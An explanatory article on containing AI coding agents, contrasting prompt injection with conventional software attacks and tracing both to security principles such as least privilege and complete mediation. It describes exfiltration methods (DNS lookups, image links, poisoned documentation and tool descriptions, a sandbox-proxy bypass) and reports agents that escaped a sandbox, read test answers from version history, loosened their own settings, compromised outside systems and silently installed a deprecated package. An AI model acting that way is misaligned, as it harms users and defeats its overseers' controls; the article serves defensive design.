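# Containing AI agents against manipulation of the model and attacks on the software around it

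## What containment of an AI agent is, and the parts it has to cover

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or calling web services. Containment means limiting what the agent can do, whatever it tries to do. Engineers run the agent's commands in a closed environment, restrict the network addresses it can reach and keep passwords and access tokens away from it. Computer scientists have studied how to run untrusted programs since at least the early 1970s, but the access people give to agents has grown quickly. *How we contain Claude across products*, by engineers at Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to grant a year earlier.

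An attacker can turn an agent against its user by getting the model to read text that steers it, or by exploiting an ordinary software flaw in the programs around the model. A containment design has to deal with both, so it has to start from a list of those programs.

### One task, from request to effect

The running example is a coding agent. A developer has cloned a third-party repository, copying other people's project to her laptop, and asks the agent to fix a bug in it. The agent runs in a container, which has its own view of files and processes but shares the laptop's operating system. The agent can contact two outside destinations: a package registry, from which programs download the libraries they depend on, and the programming interface (API) of the company that hosts the model. This list of permitted destinations is called an egress allowlist.

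The developer also has a token that lets anyone who holds it change her projects on her code-hosting site. A credential broker, a small program outside the container, stores the token and adds it to requests it approves. The agent also has one tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent, often over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This server reads and updates the project's issue tracker. It runs on the laptop outside the container and has its own login.

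The developer types a message asking for a fix to the crash in issue 212. It goes first to the orchestration code, which many engineers call the harness. This program builds the model's input, reads its output, runs tool calls, and loads configuration and plugins. It combines her message with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any instruction files in the project folder, then sends all of it to the model provider. The model returns text. It can act only by including a tool call in that text, which is a request in a fixed format that the orchestration code can carry out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. The loop matters for security because the result of each call becomes part of the model's next input.

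The first call asks the tool server for the text of issue 212. Anyone with an account on the tracker may have written that text, and it is now in the model's input alongside the developer's request. The second call runs the project's tests. The orchestration code starts them in the runtime, the environment where the agent's commands and generated code execute. Here, the runtime is the container. A stranger wrote the tests, and they run with every permission the container allows, whether or not the model has read them.

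A library is missing, so the agent's next command downloads it. The request leaves the container through a proxy, which checks that the destination is on the allowlist and forwards the request to the registry. After a few more rounds the tests pass, and the agent pushes the corrected code to the developer's copy of the project on the hosting site. The push contains no secret when it leaves the container. The broker checks it against its rules and adds the token.

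An agent's stored state is what remains when a session ends, such as edited files, downloaded libraries, logs, and perhaps a file of notes for its next session. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions that reach these files will load again each time the agent starts.

One small bug fix therefore involves a model, orchestration code, a tool server, a runtime, a proxy, credentials and stored state. Only the model is a new kind of component, and the rest are familiar kinds of programs and data. An agent's actions also consist of ordinary operations (reading files, opening network connections and starting processes), which is why Anthropic considers mature security tools a workable defence for agents.

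### Containment, supervision and training

Containment is one of several ways to keep an agent from doing harm. Another is supervision, in which a person or a second program approves or refuses each action the agent proposes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began this way. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most requests. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw, and this fatigue appeared within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent mid-task more often, so they were still overseeing it, but by watching for drift instead of checking each step.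 Drift gets harder to spot as the agent's commands get longer.

A program can approve an agent's commands in place of a person. Claude Code's "auto mode" passes commands to a classifier, itself a model, which blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. The classifier may well be a better approver than a busy developer late in the day, but it is still a form of supervision, with a known error rate.

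A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions that appear in a web page, and it can add system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and classifiers for the same purpose. These measures change what the agent tends to do, but not what it is able to do. In the running example, good training makes the agent unlikely to try to send source code to an unknown server, and the proxy blocks the connection if it tries anyway.

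Containment can also replace some supervision. Anthropic later added a sandbox to Claude Code that let the agent write inside the project folder without asking and blocked network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures interruptions and is little direct evidence of safety, but fewer interruptions explain why developers accept the restrictions, since they can leave the agent to work inside a boundary they trust.

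Containment limits an agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and gain more access. In April 2026 the company held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

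A rough estimate for the coding agent starts from the assumption that an attacker completely controls everything the model writes. The agent could then ruin or copy the cloned project. It could send data to the registry and the model provider's API in any form those services accept, push code wherever the broker's rules permit, and alter the issue tracker as far as the tool server's login allows. It could not read the developer's other projects or her private keys unless someone had made those folders visible inside the container. The estimate does not account for how likely any of this is. It also depends on the container, the proxy and the broker all working, and a flaw in the container could extend the blast radius to the whole laptop.

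### Three sources of risk and three places of defence

Anthropic names three sources of risk, two of which are user misuse and model misbehaviour. In user misuse, a user directs the agent to do something harmful out of malice or haste, such as getting round a check that is holding up the work. Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody requested. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are better at finding workarounds that no one thought to block.

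The remaining source is external attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network. They are the main subject from here on. Their attacks include prompt injection, which manipulates the model by placing instructions in its input, and conventional attacks on the runtime, the orchestration layer or the proxy, which exploit flaws in code or configuration and don't depend on deceiving the model. Misuse and misbehaviour remain relevant because one limit often protects against all three. For example, if the code-hosting token never enters the container, no one can steal it from there, whether the attempt began with a careless user, unexpected model behaviour or a stranger's comment on an issue.

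The defences also go in three places. In the environment, engineers set hard boundaries such as sandboxes, virtual machines, file-system limits and controls on outgoing traffic. At the model, they apply the training, prompts and classifiers described above. The third place is the external content that the agent can reach through tool servers, plugins and web searches. A connector to a code-hosting site can pass every malware scan and still deliver a README file (a project's introductory page) containing hostile instructions, so checking the software that fetches the content is not enough. Defenders can inspect what a tool returns before the model receives it, or narrow what the tool may do.

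Christodorescu and colleagues divide the field differently, into model-level, system-level and user-level defences. The user level includes approvals, permission scoping and monitoring. The two schemes cover mostly the same techniques. Anthropic's has an advantage for the coding agent because it treats incoming content as a separate area to defend, and an outsider is most likely to start with the issue text and the repository.

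### The older ideas behind agent containment

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how a customer could run somebody else's program, a "service", on private data without the data reaching the service's owner. He collected ways in which the service might leak the data. It could write a file that its owner reads later or, less obviously, encode the data in the bill for its work. It could also vary its use of the processor so that another program could pick up the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. He considered it impractical to prevent leaks by forbidding a confined program to call any other program.

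The rule matters for the package registry in the running example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and others, discusses an incident in which agents under internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, could reach a shared package-registry service. The agents used it to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate and to make requests to the wider internet. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. The network policy did not cover this indirect path through the registry, which was wrongly assumed to do nothing but fetch packages. The paper recommends enforcing the policy across shared services and indirect paths as well as on the agents' own connections.

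One of four ideas from this older literature that recur in agent design is the reference monitor, a component that checks every security-relevant action against a policy before it happens. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He credited the concept to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. He required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to operate on every request, and to be small enough to test and analyse. He called it "a device to provide containment of programs in execution", which is close to how "containment" is used today. The proxy in the running example is a reference monitor for network traffic, provided the container has no other route to the network.

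Anderson's second condition is nearly the same as the principle of complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines that principle as checking every access to every object for authority. They were suspicious of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. If an administrator withdraws someone's access to a file at noon, an attempt at 12:01 must fail, even though the same request succeeded that morning. The principle also covers start-up, recovery and shutdown, so an agent's checks must already be in force while the orchestration code is loading its configuration.

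The principle of least privilege, that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs, comes from the same paper. A broker follows this principle if it adds the developer's token only to pushes to one repository. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so they were already arguing for a small blast radius. They saw a violation of their principles as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review that part of the design carefully, and did not offer the principles as absolute rules.

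Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) applied computer security of this kind to AI in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They considered a future artificial general intelligence being tested in a laboratory, and defined containment as the barriers that would stop it from falsifying its tests, acquiring resources or breaking into other computers. They graded these barriers partly by what researchers would tolerate. Heavy containment might reduce the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as specialised hardware. Light containment consists of virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, and includes all the barriers around the coding agent.

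They treated the AI itself as the adversary, so parts of the paper don't fit a tool whose most likely attacker is whoever wrote a package or an issue comment. They also saw containment as a way to test such systems, not as a long-term solution. One practical observation still applies here: every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They therefore recommended several dissimilar layers, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole system.

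Any component may contain a flaw, so it matters how many must work correctly for the limits to hold. Those components form the trusted computing base (TCB), the last of the four ideas. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes any hardware, firmware or software that helps enforce the security policy. For example, the core of the laptop's operating system is part of the TCB because it imposes the restrictions that make up the container's walls, and a flaw there can remove them. "Trusted" means only that the system depends on the component. Anderson's third condition explains why engineers want the TCB to be small. He thought the operating systems of 1972, at more than 100,000 instructions, were practically impossible to validate.

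Christodorescu and colleagues observed that in many AI systems the model becomes a central part of the trusted computing base (TCB). They saw this as a weakness, because a monitor that refuses 99% of improper requests still allows 1%, which attackers can exploit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the model outside the TCB, much as an operating system does with an ordinary program, and adds that any interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use. The positions differ partly because the earlier paper describes systems that rely on the model to enforce their rules, while the later one recommends building systems that do not.

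The running example's TCB excludes the model and includes the laptop's operating system and container software, the proxy with its allowlist, and the broker with its rules. The orchestration code runs inside the container, so a flaw in it should not by itself lift the network limits or expose the token. But if it is the only component that requests the developer's approval before a risky command runs, it belongs to the TCB for that limit. The tool server also belongs to the TCB if its checks are all that keep the agent from editing every project on the tracker.

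## How manipulating a model differs from attacking the software around it

Suppose the coding agent sends the developer's source code to a stranger. A comment on issue 212 may have manipulated the model into sending it, or the library that the agent downloaded may have contained code that sent it without involving the model. The loss is the same, but the two cases need different fixes. An investigator can tell them apart by asking which component departed from its specification, meaning what its author intended it to do and to refuse.

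When an attacker manipulates a model, all the code may work as written, including the orchestration code that passes the comment to the model and the tool that carries out the model's request. The attacker changes only what the model uses its authority for. In a conventional attack, some code or configuration allows something its author meant to prevent. Checking whether a component behaved as intended works best for ordinary software, because a model has trained tendencies but no exact specification to check against.

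The theft of credentials through agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, is a clear example of a conventional software attack. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), an attacker published two malicious releases of the toolkit on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, in November 2026. Each release installed a file that runs whenever Python starts, even if nobody uses the toolkit. The malicious code collected passwords and access tokens, requested new ones from cloud services and sent the results to an outside address. The attack did not require a model to read anything, and it broke the assumption that a package under Microsoft's name contains only Microsoft's code. PyPI quarantined both releases, and the security company StepSecurity advised users to rebuild affected machines and return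 to the last clean version.

If the library missing from the cloned project had contained such code, the code would have run inside the container, which held no code-hosting token. The proxy would have refused the code's connection to an unlisted address.

### The confused deputy

Misuse of legitimate authority is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given the compiler a licence to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging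 output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy explained that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not keep them separate. The coding agent is in a similar position because it acts with the developer's authority and the tool server's login while reading text from strangers. If a stranger's comment leads it to push a harmful change, the stranger has used the developer's authority without having her token.

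Hardy's diagnosis also complicates the test. He thought the code for writing debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence, which would make the Tymshare incident partly a configuration error. Incidents involving agents are often partly configuration errors too, since manipulating an agent does little harm if it has little access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) assumes that all the infrastructure works as designed and traces the risk to tools with more privilege than the task needs. In one of its scenarios, a coding agent follows commands suggested in a README. The commands inherit credentials from the environment they run in, and the agent sends those credentials to an attacker without exploiting any vulnerability.

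Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would write statistics with its own capability and debugging output with one supplied by the user. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. This works because the compiler's programmers know, at each point in the program, whose request it is serving. There is no point inside a model where its designers know this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that trusted and untrusted text reach a model in a single stream, and therefore doubts that any defence inside the model can separate them reliably.

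### How hostile text reaches the model

A prompt injection is direct if the instructions arrive through the user. For example, someone posing as a colleague might email a developer a prompt for setting up a project, with one step that sends a private file to an outside address. When she pastes the prompt into the agent, the instructions appear to come from her.

An injection is indirect if the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads. The hostile comment on issue 212 is an example, and its writer never needs to contact the developer. A README, a test file or a web page can also carry such instructions. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) covers research by the security company Noma Security, which cites the ContextCrush case. In that case, a developer using the coding tool Cursor asked for ordinary help, and the agent fetched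 documentation from a poisoned library. The documentation contained hidden instructions to read local files and post their contents in an issue the attacker controlled.

Tool poisoning puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads along with the developer's request. A hostile tool server could describe its issue-reading tool accurately and then add that every request must include the contents of some other file. The description can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks from a software security non-profit, also applies the term to tampering with the tools themselves and their outputs.

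Agent skills are hard to classify as either content or software. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that a user installs to extend what an agent can do. The model is supposed to follow these instructions, so a hostile author does not have to hide instructions in data.

### Cases that are hard to classify

An early version of Claude Code failed in both ways at once. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code: Data Exfiltration with DNS* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secrets and leak them through a command such as ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the computer's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and that lookup can carry data out. Claude Code could run ping without approval because its developers had listed it as harmless.

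The model misused its authority, and the list permitted network traffic that was meant to require the user's approval. The official records treat the case mainly as a software flaw. The title of MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) attributes the problem to the list, while NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that reliable exploitation requires getting untrusted content into the model's input. Anthropic removed the commands from the list, according to a summary on daily.dev, and versions from 1.0.4 onwards contain the fix. This closed one route for sending data out but did not make the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction.

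When an attacker deceives the user, even the model may have done its job. After an internal exercise in which an employee pasted in a phishing prompt, Anthropic remarked that a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way. An agent is supposed to follow its user, and no software failed. The only error was the employee's belief about where the text came from and what it asked for. This is still manipulation, so an investigator who looks only for disobedience by the model would miss it.

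A prompt injection can also serve merely to trigger a software flaw. Researchers at Glow Labs found such a flaw in an old tool server that lets agents control a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) explains that an injection can make the agent use this server to start any program on the machine instead of a browser, even though the developer approved only web browsing. The server clearly departed from its specification, so this is a conventional software attack delivered through injected text.

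If the Puppeteer server could start only a browser, hostile text might still send the agent to the wrong web page, but it could no longer run commands on the laptop. If the model ignored all hostile text but the server were left unrepaired, anyone who found another way to send the server a request could still exploit its flaw.

People sometimes disagree about the specification itself. In April 2026, Ox Security claimed that MCP had a systemic vulnerability. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes its claim that attackers could run arbitrary commands on any server with a vulnerable implementation. Anthropic, which maintains MCP, called this "expected behavior", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Ox itself described the problem as a design decision, not a traditional flaw.

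The same article describes a smaller dispute over the "always allow" permission in Claude Code. Ox tested Claude Code with a malicious tool server that first asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of secrets and received it without another prompt. According to Ox, Anthropic answered that the permission is designed to work this way and that detection by the model is not a security boundary. The test cannot settle such disputes, because each side has a different specification in mind. For containment, it is safer to treat whatever the component's documentation permits as authority the agent already has, and to restrict that authority elsewhere if it is too broad.

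### Chains of both kinds

An attacker who combines the two usually manipulates the model first. The hostile text gives the attacker some control over what the agent does within its limits, and a software flaw then lets the attacker get past those limits. The DNS and Puppeteer cases both follow this order.

The proxy that was supposed to restrict Claude Code's network traffic to a list of approved hosts had a flaw that let connections reach other hosts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Aonan Guan, who found the flaw, believes an attacker could have combined it with a prompt injection to steal data. The flaw had been present since the network sandbox became generally available in October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. Anthropic released the fix in March 2026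 and said it had found the problem before receiving Guan's report.

A forgotten setting can also let an attacker get data out. In the ForcedLeak case, also from Noma's research, an attacker submitted hostile instructions through a web form that creates customer records at Salesforce, a business software company. When an employee asked the company's agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive data and leaked it through an image address on a domain still on Salesforce's list of permitted sources.

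An attack can also start with the software and then manipulate the model. Someone used a malicious pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, to exploit a weakness in how the project handled such changes and hijack Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. They then added instructions for the model to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) demonstrates another version on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, in which an attacker who already controls part of the user's computer invents browser tabs that exist only in the information the agent receives. Such an attacker could already steal credentials, but this technique also lets them shape what the agent treats as true and tells its user.

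Much of this evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations. Glow Labs, for instance, had seen no attackers exploit the Puppeteer flaw. The cases don't establish how often criminals use these chains, but they do establish that the chains work. Designers looking for flaws in a sandbox therefore have reason to assume that an attacker's commands are already running inside it.

### What the difference means for defenders

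A software flaw can be fixed for good. Once Anthropic had removed ping from the list of commands considered harmless, no prompt could put it back. Training can lower the rate at which attempts to manipulate a model succeed, but that rate has not reached zero in Anthropic's tests. An attacker who fails can rephrase the message and try again.

A patch works only if someone writes it and users install it. The maintainers of the Puppeteer server archived it in May 2025 and told Glow Labs that they would not release a fix. Yet agents keep installing servers like it, apparently because the names are in the models' training data. In one session, an agent looked up a package, learned that its owner had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user. In the agent-framework case, the attacker uploaded a second malicious release after PyPI quarantined the first, so removing the first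 release did not end the intrusion.

Reviewers look for these problems in different places. Pinning a package to a known version, checking its signature and reading its source can reveal hostile or faulty code, but Anthropic warns that such audits miss prompt injection. Some auditors also check text. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares a skill's description with both its code and its written instructions. This may catch hostile text that comes with a package, but not a comment that a stranger later adds to issue 212. A server that runs on its publisher's machines is even harder to audit, because the publisher can change it after the user approves it.

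Logs also make attacks on the software easier to spot than manipulation of the model. After the agent-framework theft, an investigator could look for the added start-up file and a connection to an unfamiliar address. But if a comment persuades the coding agent to push a harmful change, the log shows only an authorised push by the right account to the right repository. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay and will miss some attacks. Noma notes that defenders can record when a skill loads and which tools the agent calls, but can only guess which instruction led to a deleted file. If the log also kept the text the model read, an investigator could search it for suspicious instructions, though it would not prove what caused the action.

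### How common each kind is

For its report *Plug and Pray*, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm (the main registry for JavaScript packages), PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

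These are shares of the components that Ox considered suspicious, and the magazine's account does not give the number flagged. The 22% therefore can't be used to estimate how many MCP servers are hostile or how risky it is to install one. The figure for skills is probably zero partly because a skill consists largely of text and may have no installation step at which code could run.

Other scans also flag skills that are careless rather than malicious. Snyk, a software security company, found critical problems in 534 skills, or 13.4% of those it examined. That category includes exposed secrets, which can result from carelessness, as well as malware and prompt injection. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), lists at least eight manually confirmed malicious skills that were still publicly available on one marketplace at publication. Unit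 42 found that most skills departed from their declared behaviour, but attributed the vast majority of the gaps to sloppy documentation.

Review can also reduce the number of automated findings. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. Another agent reviewed 2,287 of these and upheld only 438, about 19%, which people still had to check. This percentage cannot be used to correct Ox's figures, because Trend Micro was looking for software vulnerabilities and Ox for suspicious components, but it suggests caution about any count of flags. Ox's contrast between servers and skills is useful mainly as evidence that a scanner looking only for malicious code would miss much of what Ox found suspicious.

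Only two of the ten risks on OWASP's list, tool poisoning and prompt injection, are mainly about text that the model reads, judging by their descriptions. Despite its name, "Context Injection & Over-Sharing" is described as private information passing between tasks, users or agents. The remaining seven cover exposed secrets, excessive permissions, tampered dependencies, command injection, weak authentication, missing logs and unapproved servers. Hostile text can help an attacker exploit several of these, especially command injection, but the weakness is in the software or the way people run it. The list, which is still in beta, sorts kinds of risk and does not count incidents, so it does not contradict Ox's finding that hostile text was the more common of the two signs among flagged servers and skills.

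## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

Defenders rarely know in advance whether an attack will come as text or as code, but they can decide beforehand what the agent is able to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude both recommend setting those limits in components outside the model, with training and classifiers as further protection. The paper is the stricter of the two, since it asks for a security argument that would hold whichever model the agent used. Neither text numbers its premises, but the reasoning they share depends on four:

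1. A model that reads hostile text will sometimes do what the text asks.
2. A limit outside the model holds whatever caused the action.
3. The code that enforces the limit is more dependable than the model.
4. The limit can be tight and still leave the agent useful.

### Models that read hostile text sometimes comply

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, reporting test results that include how often prompt injection succeeds. The figures below come from the company's containment post, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan is a security company that builds prompt injection tests.

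| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
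| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the tests differ. The repeated attempts against Opus 4.7 were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed the text in response to earlier results.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 4.7, with *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this gives 9.5%, but the measured rate was 5–6%. Rounding could explain the whole gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.05% also rounds to 0.1% and gives 4.9% after 100 attempts.

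If attempts against Opus 4.5 were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100. The measured rate after 100 tries is 63%, a gap too large for rounding to explain. Some test scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. If one scenario in 100 gave way to a tenth of attempts and the other 99 never did, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have broken the weak one and none of the others, so the rate would be only 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure pushes the rate up. The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

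Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding environment but failed often when it worked through a graphical interface, where added safeguards lowered the 78.6% attack success rate only to 57.1%. Coding agents are not reliably safe either. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rise is probably due to the different attack rather than a weaker model.

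A model developer could object that robustness keeps improving, and that outside limits will soon not be worth their drawbacks. On the same benchmark, Opus 5 cut the attack success rate within 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

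Zero failures in 129 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test. Progress is also uneven across companies. In the comparison Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against its predecessor. A coding agent's developer may also want to change models without redoing the security analysis.

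Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing the defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how researchers tried for years to make image classifiers resist deceptive inputs, and attackers repeatedly got past them. For language models it cites *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). Attack success against most of them had originally been reported as near zero, but earlier evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of attack texts or weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of these methods need more computing power or more access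 to the model than an ordinary criminal has, and the study predates the models in the lower rows of the table. It is therefore better evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed test can understate the risk than it is of how often Opus 5 would fail.

Tests outside the developers' own programmes also find higher attack success rates. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency balance. It tried 169 attacks on each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Instructions that an unverified participant posted in a group chat worked on every model. The orchestration code may be partly responsible, since some software passes group messages to the model in a role normally used for instructions.

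The premise needs only "sometimes", and all this evidence supports it. Better models do reduce how often the outside limit has to act.

### An outside limit holds whatever caused the action

In Anthropic's internal phishing exercise of February 2026, one step of the emailed prompt told Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude leaked the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

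Low scores on injection benchmarks don't show how a model will handle this case. Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and they treat text from the user as evidence of that. Here the user had entered the instructions, so there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped the leak, by restricting outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials outside the files the agent could reach. If the developer in the running example pasted in the same prompt, her agent would find no credentials file in the container, and the proxy would block the unlisted address anyway.

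*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes a boundary that a prompt describes from one that a separate check enforces. In simplified form, if a model proposes a forbidden action with probability *p*, and the check wrongly passes such proposals with probability *r*, the action happens with probability *p* × *r*. A warning in the prompt can lower *p* but not *r*. In the phishing exercise, *p* was about 0.96. A proxy that refuses every unlisted address has *r* = 0, so the probability of the action is zero whatever the value of *p*.

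*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers evidence from outside Anthropic by checking eleven attacks on real products against five security principles. Least privilege and complete mediation are as Saltzer and Schroeder defined them, and tamper resistance is Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor. Secure information flow means that sensitive data must not reach untrusted places. The fifth principle, which the paper calls "human weak link", requires a design to allow for people who misread a prompt, misconfigure a policy or write a bug. The paper classifies all eleven attacks as failures of information flow, so the table below lists only violations of the other four principles.

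| Attack | What hostile text led to | Other principles marked | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data hidden in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation | Inspect links; require approval for sensitive data |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent's files published online | Least privilege | Restrict the ports a tool may open |
| Devin, secret leaks | Secrets sent out by shell or browser | Least privilege | Block unlisted servers and reads of secret files |
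| ChatGPT memory | Later conversations copied to an attacker | Tamper resistance | Keep third-party content out of memory |
| Amp | The agent loosened its own settings | Tamper resistance | Make settings read-only for the agent |
| DeepSeek | A login token stolen through the browser | Complete mediation | Separate uploaded data from web code |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Control codes run by the user's terminal | Complete mediation | Filter the model's output |
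| ChatGPT Operator | Personal data copied to a hostile page | Human weak link | Sandboxing or information-flow control |
| Cursor | Secrets leaked after reading a ticket | Least privilege | Limit file access to the current project |
| Claude Code, DNS | Secrets sent out in address lookups | Least privilege | Remove the commands from the approved list |
| AI ClickFix | A hostile command pasted into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link | Separate web content from system tools |

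Least privilege has six marks, complete mediation has three, and tamper resistance and human weak link have two each. The paper's written case descriptions don't entirely match these marks. They also list least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack and complete mediation and tamper resistance for the Cursor attack, and they omit human weak link for Operator.

These small differences matter less than how the cases were selected. Ten of the eleven come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which is also among the paper's listed affiliations, and the marks are judgements made in hindsight. Information flow scores eleven partly because the paper uses the term broadly. For Devin's exposed ports, for example, it counts the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation. The table shows that defenders could have stopped each attack at some point other than the model's decision,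 but not how many attacks in general they could stop that way. The paper itself describes several of the remedies as incomplete or as open research problems.

An agent can still do harm through actions that its limits permit. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose gym reservation it could change. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* warns that the Codex coding agent could alter a package installed in the project folder, and that the developer's editor might later run that package outside the sandbox. Data can also leave through an approved address, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work.

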